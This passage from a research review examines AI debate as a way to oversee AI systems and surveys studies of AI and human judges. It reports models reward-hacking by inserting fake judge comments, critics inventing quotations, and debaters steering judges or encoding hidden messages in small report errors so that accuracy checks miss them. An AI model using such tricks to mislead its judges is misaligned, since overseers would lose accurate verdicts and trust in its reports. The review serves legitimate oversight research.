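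With the huge number, Bob can say that each of Alice's statements has a 50% chance of being true. To win, Alice has to know which estimates are too low and which are too high, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Her guesses are right half the time, so she earns nothing on average by lying, while an honest prover can earn more.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can defend himself in this way with about as much computation as Alice uses. They also prove that an honest Alice can win, but only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right is unstable. If Bob lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 99%, and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds falls to 37%. An argument that needs only two of three independent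 pieces of evidence would still have a 99.97% chance of holding after the same change. The July 2026 version corrects an error that three co-authors found in an earlier version's definition of stability.

When an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the method rejects a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. Rejecting both makes the method safer but less useful, and nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

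In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's explanation, Barnes praised the mathematics but doubted that it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She noted that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can build up, including an ordinary mathematical proof, and she didn't think the method solved her original examples. Irving agreed overall and added that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. If the prover is a stronger system, it may steer the debate in ways the estimator can't handle.

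An early attempt to train systems this way did not reach an honest equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a language model with about a billion parameters debate questions about long passages. The systems settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou conclude that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that exists in theory. But they trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, not to beat the prover, so their systems weren't playing quite the game that the theorem describes. The models were also tiny by current standards, which makes it harder still to tell whether the method was at fault.

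### Training against an imperfect judge

Better rules for debaters don't correct a judge's misreading of evidence. In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. One debater, Alice, could word her claims to exploit this bias, and her opponent, Bob, would lose whether he followed it or contradicted it. Irving replied that such a bias can cause failure even if the judge considers every branch of every argument. A debate that accurately predicts the result of that exhaustive process would then give the wrong answer.

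The UK institute's researchers make the same issue explicit in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They would train the system through debate and argue that it is safe because four things are true:

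- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
- At that equilibrium, the system's answers are nearly always correct.
- Continued training keeps them that way during use.
- The occasional mistake can't do unacceptable harm.

The argument about correct answers assumes "good human input", meaning that judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. Buhl and colleagues would use a model that imitates human judges, because people's time is expensive. The assumption therefore requires both that the people judge well and that the model imitates them well.

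Irving and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to average out during training, but they worry about systematic ones. Consider two judges who are each right 90% of the time. If one makes mistakes at random, the honest debater wins nine times in ten on every kind of question, and training still favors honesty. If the other is always wrong about one kind of question, a dishonest debater wins every debate of that kind, and training teaches both debaters to give the false answer. A majority vote of several judges, as they suggest, would help with random mistakes but not with a bias that all the judges share.

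If the inference from the disclosure results is right, the judge's systematic mistakes that matter most are those about the weight of evidence. An opponent can offset them only by persuading the judge to weigh the evidence differently. Irving and colleagues expect good debaters to try to influence a judge's biases. This will help if reducing a bias is easier than amplifying it, and will do harm otherwise.

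Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, but warn that success there may not carry over to less exact subjects. They also suggest allowing debaters to block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge. Even a competent judge who sees only the last step of a long argument may not notice that a debater has used one term in two senses at different points. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

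### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debate can shape what the judge believes about other things even if it always ends in the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater arguing this could prove it in several ways. To also lead the judge to blame poor maintenance, the debater can choose the evidence that points in that direction, while making only true statements and still bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

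Milgrom and Roberts's proof doesn't cover this case, because it concerns only the decision the senders disagree about. The opponent is arguing that the bridge is safe. Pointing out that a flood caused the damage would mean admitting the damage, so neither debater has a reason to mention the flood. It therefore matters again whether the judge considers what the debaters left out. If she doesn't, she may come away with a false belief about maintenance, even after a long debate.

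In Holland and colleagues' model of the problem, Alice reports a probability at every step of a long computation, and Bob can challenge any report. The judge rejects a challenged report only if it is wrong by more than a set amount. Alice can therefore shift every report slightly up or down, depending on some hidden fact, with little effect on her chance of winning. Someone who reads the whole transcript can learn the fact from the pattern. The information leaked grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift until the fact is fully revealed. If Alice halves the shift, she needs four times as many steps to leak the same amount.

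The theorem is about how much a transcript reveals, not whether it misleads anyone, so it supports the bridge example only indirectly. It does show that a debater still has some freedom to pursue another aim when each statement is checked for accuracy.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over a run of recent reports. Averaging over 100 steps makes the check ten times as sensitive to a steady shift as checking a single step. For shifts large enough to detect, Alice's chance of winning falls to at most 1 in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The judge has to do more work to run the check, and smaller shifts still go undetected. Alice could also alternate between reports that are slightly too high and slightly too low, keeping the average near zero while encoding her message in the order of the errors.

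## How AI and human judges handle omitted and misleading evidence

If the inference from the disclosure theorems is right, an opponent does much more to protect a judge who misreads silence than one who misreads the evidence she sees. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction with people and AI models as judges. Few of them set out to study disclosure games, so most of their results are only indirect evidence.

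### AI receivers with a single sender

AI models now screen job applications, insurance claims and sales listings that other AI models have helped to write. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) model this situation as a game called MixTalk. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about, for example, a used car, each with a value from 0 to 4. It chooses which values to state and adds a short sales pitch. The receiver has a budget of two to eight checks per game, but only half of the facts are checkable. It then estimates every value, including those the sender left out.

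The sender may lie, but it loses its whole reward if a fully reliable check exposes a false claim. Each value it states also lowers its payoff. The sender is rewarded for high guesses by the receiver on some facts and for accurate guesses on others, and the receiver knows which incentive applies to each fact. Five AI models played both roles against one another.

To find out how reliable evidence changes behavior, Mahmud and colleagues reran the games of one pair, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver, under two other sets of rules. When the receiver could see the true value of anything the sender disclosed, the sender largely stopped fabricating and left out unflattering facts instead. When claims were free and the receiver couldn't check any of them (cheap talk), fabrication rose sharply. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with reliable disclosure and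 least accurate with cheap talk, so for this pair at least, omitting facts did less harm than fabricating them.

Mahmud and colleagues also measured how receivers treated omitted facts. For each one, they subtracted the receiver's estimate of its value from the average value the receiver had reason to expect before the game, then weighted the difference by the fact's importance to the receiver. They call the total *pessimism*. A receiver that gives every omitted fact its expected value scores 0, and one that gives them lower values scores above 0. In the games with 12 facts, the five models averaged between 0.03 and 0.10. In the games with 24 facts, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini scored between −0.02 and 0, so on balance they treated an omitted fact as average or slightly better.

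Scores this close to zero suggest weak skepticism, but scores also stay low when senders omit little. In the small games, the omitted facts carried about 28% of the total weight on average. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the receiver initially expects 0.5. A receiver that assumed the worst about every omission would score only about 0.14, so Grok's 0.10 could reflect considerable skepticism. The large games provide stronger evidence, because senders omitted about 59% of the weight and a receiver that assumed the worst would score about 0.30, while three of the actual receivers scored about 0.

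Even those receivers may have been right. Because the sender pays for each claim, it may omit a value that is good but not worth the price, as in Verrecchia's model, or a fact that the receiver can guess from related ones. Showing that the receivers were naive would require comparing their estimates with the true average of the omitted values, as Jin and colleagues did with hidden numbers. The pessimism measure compares the estimates only with what the receiver expected beforehand.

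Receivers reacted to silence to some extent. As a sender, Gemini left out 52% of the weight in small games and 77% in large ones, and Mahmud and colleagues found that this made receivers more pessimistic and reduced its influence. In the pair that played under all three sets of rules, the receiver became more pessimistic about omitted facts as evidence became less reliable, whereas in theory silence is most suspicious when the sender could easily have proved good news. The receiver may have been reacting to the sender's general untrustworthiness instead of inferring why a particular fact was missing. The comparison is imperfect, though, because letting senders make claims freely also removes one innocent reason for silence.

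Skill in one role didn't carry over to the other. Kimi was the second-best sender and the second-worst receiver, while Gemini was the best receiver and the second-worst sender. Results like these also depend on how strategic the senders are. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found that AI senders in a cheap-talk game revealed far more than theory predicts.

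### Noticing that something is missing

A judge has to notice that something is missing before it can infer why. Many doctors now use AI systems to draft clinical notes from consultations, and a second AI model often checks the note against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such judges find omissions. Nobody in this setting hides anything on purpose, and the judge has the whole transcript, so it only has to compare two texts and doesn't need to consider a sender's motives.

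Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. In 298 of the copies a fact was missing, and in the other 202 something was false or altered. They tested eight versions of a judge, varying whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and whether it answered once or eight times.

The judges rated the flawed copy below the correct note in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was a false or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. These figures count ties as half, and guessing would give 50%. The judge that Fox and colleagues' own company uses had the same weakness, at 89% and 52% respectively.

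In practice a judge sees one note and has no correct copy to compare it with. The table shows how often four designs flagged a note with an omission, and how often they wrongly flagged a complete one.

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, averaged over eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict, combined over eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% |
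| Separate check of each fact on a list | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts, with time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first two rows show standard judges instructed to check completeness. The yes-or-no version's result is less impressive than it looks because it also rejected a third of the perfect notes. Changing the wording helped a little. When Fox and colleagues explicitly told their company's judge to report omissions, it flagged 26% of the notes that had one, up from 16%, but it also wrongly flagged 12% of complete notes.

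On a smaller set of pairs, a plain judge improved from 57% to 67% on omissions when given a large reasoning budget. A judge with a carefully written prompt for finding omissions improved only from 63.5% to 64.9%, which could be chance. Larger budgets also made judges better at spotting false or altered statements, so the gap between the two kinds of error widened, although this comparison used only 20 pairs.

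In the most successful approach, one model listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge then checked whether the note contained each one. This method ranked 79% of the omission pairs correctly on the smaller set. Fox and colleagues think it works because an omission, unlike a false statement, leaves no words for the judge to examine. The list replaces the open question "what is missing?" with specific ones, such as "does the note mention the antibiotic allergy?"

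The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement. A judge that had the list but still gave one overall score reached only 63%. One missing fact out of about 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues therefore flag a note whenever any critical fact is absent. Even this rule misses three-quarters of the notes with omissions, and it caught none of the cases in which the note still mentioned the deleted fact elsewhere.

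Physicians may not share this blindness to omissions. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, finding a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

Here, the list of presence checks comes from the transcript. A receiver in a disclosure game has no transcript, but in a debate the opponent could supply the checks. A debater who points out that the note leaves out an allergy gives the judge a specific claim to check, which AI judges do well. This is a reason to expect that an opponent would help a judge who overlooks omissions, though Fox and colleagues didn't test it.

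### Debates about a passage the judge cannot see

The best-known debate experiments are fairly close to a disclosure game. Debaters read a long story, while the judge sees only a question about it, two possible answers and what the debaters say. The debaters can quote the story, and the system marks genuine quotations, so the quotations serve as verifiable evidence. Researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The experimenters usually assign that answer, choosing a wrong one half the time.

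Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer such questions. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates between people. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports that human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they answered without help or access to the story.

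*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, where each judge heard from a single adviser, to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges in Khan and colleagues' consultancies agreed more often with more persuasive advisers and became less accurate as a result, whereas greater persuasive skill in debates made judges more accurate. Disclosure theory would predict this difference if judges allowed too little for what a lone adviser left out, and opponents in debates quoted the missing evidence. But judges may also have believed bad arguments about passages they did see, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two mistakes.

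Much of the improvement probably came from debaters showing the judge parts of the story. These experiments don't show exactly how much, because the tasks and judges also changed. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too, and Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that, with nothing hidden, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone. Revealing hidden passages is still useful, and it is the benefit that Milgrom and Roberts's theorem predicts, but it does little for a judge who already has every relevant fact and can't work out what the facts imply.

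### People judging AI debates

Later experiments have tested debate on real-world claims, about which judges already have beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to decide whether statements about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical of them. The AI advisers could cite scientific sources, and judges could question the advisers during the exchange.

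People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy, in which they could question a lone adviser. The adviser had more influence than the small change in average accuracy suggests. Judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since an adviser arguing for the right answer changed a mistaken judge's mind 75% of the time, while one arguing against a judge's right answer left the judge wrong 51% of the time.

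Having an opponent limited this damage for judges with mainstream views, who went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. The two methods produced similar patterns for skeptical judges. Rahman and colleagues didn't record whether judges changed their minds because of what the adviser omitted or because they gave too much weight to what it said.

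A larger study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar contrast. It ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as "mirror life" or the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read one exchange, either between AI systems or with a single AI system, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden source and could write up to 100 words per turn.

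Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the range of chance. Because the debate group started lower, its 16-point gain left it only about 9 points ahead, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Group voting helped, with accuracy reaching 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not raise accuracy further.

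Among human judges who had read a debate, the most confident quarter or so were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Someone using debate to supervise an AI system could therefore discard the less confident verdicts, but would then have no answer to most questions.

### AI judges with all the evidence in front of them

AI judges have done well less consistently. In the same October study, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude's change and most of the others were too small to distinguish from chance. Judges could do worse when instructed to hold a false belief about the topic. Under these instructions, Claude started at 13% and dropped to 8% after the debates. It had read both sides, so the drop came from how it weighed the arguments rather than from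 anything the debaters had hidden.

Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges on the COVID-19 claims. After a debate, an ordinary AI judge reached 69.8% accuracy, about the same as people, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. An AI judge's accuracy on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looks more closely at when a critic helps. Its experiments used programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model saw the whole problem and solution and judged whether the solution was right. The proposer always defended its own answer, which makes the comparison between debate and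 a lone adviser fairer than if the adviser had to defend an answer it would reject.

The researchers scored judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
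|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

A critic made a large difference for three of the five pairs, although a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain in the top row to 7.3 points. Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The two judges that didn't benefit checked the solution less often when there was a critic. They summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it against the solution.

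Withheld evidence contributed little to these failures, because the judge could see everything it needed. The judge had trouble using what it saw, and adding a critic didn't fix that. But the critics in the two unsuccessful pairs were no better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they may have had little to offer. Five pairs are too few to show which problem mattered more.

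Two further results fit the disclosure theorems. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser didn't produce the same benefit, just as adding a sender with the same interests doesn't guarantee disclosure. Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals changed hardly any verdicts. Once someone has pointed to a possible error in a visible solution, the verdict depends on whether the judge checks it.

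Debate did worse on harder questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The questions were too hard for the weak AI judges, and no text was hidden from them.

| What the judge saw | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
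| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Each model's separate argument | 57.0% |
| A joint attempt by the two models to settle their disagreement | 62.1% |

The debates came down to two answers, so 49.2% is about what a judge would get by guessing at random. The judge did better when the models made their cases without replying to each other, so the replies seem to have lowered accuracy. None of these methods matched the 64.6% a judge would have scored by always siding with the stronger of the two models.

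In the joint method, the models looked for the precise point on which they differed, and either could change its answer. They nearly always agreed in the end, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method removes the judge's errors because it leaves the judge little to decide. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth, and warn that two models can agree on a false answer. In an additional test with one pair of experts, stronger judges did better with ordinary debate.

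### Training against a judge's weaknesses

A judge's mistakes matter more in *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), where one model's verdicts serve as rewards for training another. The model in training may learn to give answers that the judge wrongly rewards, a problem known as *reward hacking*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic would prevent this on competition-style mathematics problems.

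Alice, the model in training, wrote a solution. In the baseline, a weaker judge read it and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, Bob, a second copy of the same model, wrote a critique before the judge decided, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure progress, except when they trained a separate model directly on them for comparison.

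Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers as the reward. The peaks differ little, but accuracy then declined in the baseline and stayed near its peak with debate. In the baseline, Alice had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of her solutions included them. The judge's written reasoning also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice didn't develop these tricks when Bob was present.

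One of Bob's most effective ways to convince the judge was to point out steps that Alice had skipped. Once he named a missing step, the judge could look for it in the solution. This fits Fox and colleagues' explanation of why presence checks work, although the judge might have noticed the gaps anyway.

Having an opponent also created new ways to mislead the judge. In early trials with no length limit on critiques, Bob wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also acknowledge that a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error.

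The judge preferred longer critiques, and Alice couldn't counter this because she had no way to make a false critique shorter. Her position was much like that of a rival facing a receiver who counts the pieces of evidence instead of judging their strength.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, which the judge could have checked against the text. Letting Alice reply raised the model's accuracy considerably, almost to the level it had reached with the ordinary judge and no reply. An opponent can therefore correct some misreadings of visible evidence, at least when the correction is as simple as pointing out a false quotation.

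Another experiment separated Bob's knowledge from his ability to persuade. He learned to judge solutions well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for judging them correctly himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the right verdict. Of all these results, this one comes closest to the prediction that an honest opponent can't easily correct a judge who misreads what she sees. The evidence still comes from one judge and one kind of problem, and Kenton and colleagues think that noisy feedback may also have slowed Bob down.

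### Measuring how a judge reads silence

None of these studies measures how the same judge interprets silence both with one sender and with two opposed senders. MixTalk records a receiver's estimates of omitted facts, but its sender never has an opponent. The debate experiments compare one adviser with two and record verdicts and confidence, so they can't distinguish a judge who learns to suspect silence from one who stays naive but hears the missing fact from the other side. Sheth asked people about silence with one sender and with two, but neither sender could expose the other.

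The number game would be enough for a test. An AI model could play the receiver, first against the seller alone and then against the seller and his rival. It would state its guess whenever a sender stayed silent. In further rounds, both senders would have to show everything they had, and the receiver would have to weigh items of very different importance.

The theory predicts that a naive judge will do well once the rival joins, but that a judge that counts items will keep making large errors. If the naive judge did no better with a rival that always had the evidence and could show it without penalty, something would be wrong with applying Milgrom and Roberts's argument to AI judges.
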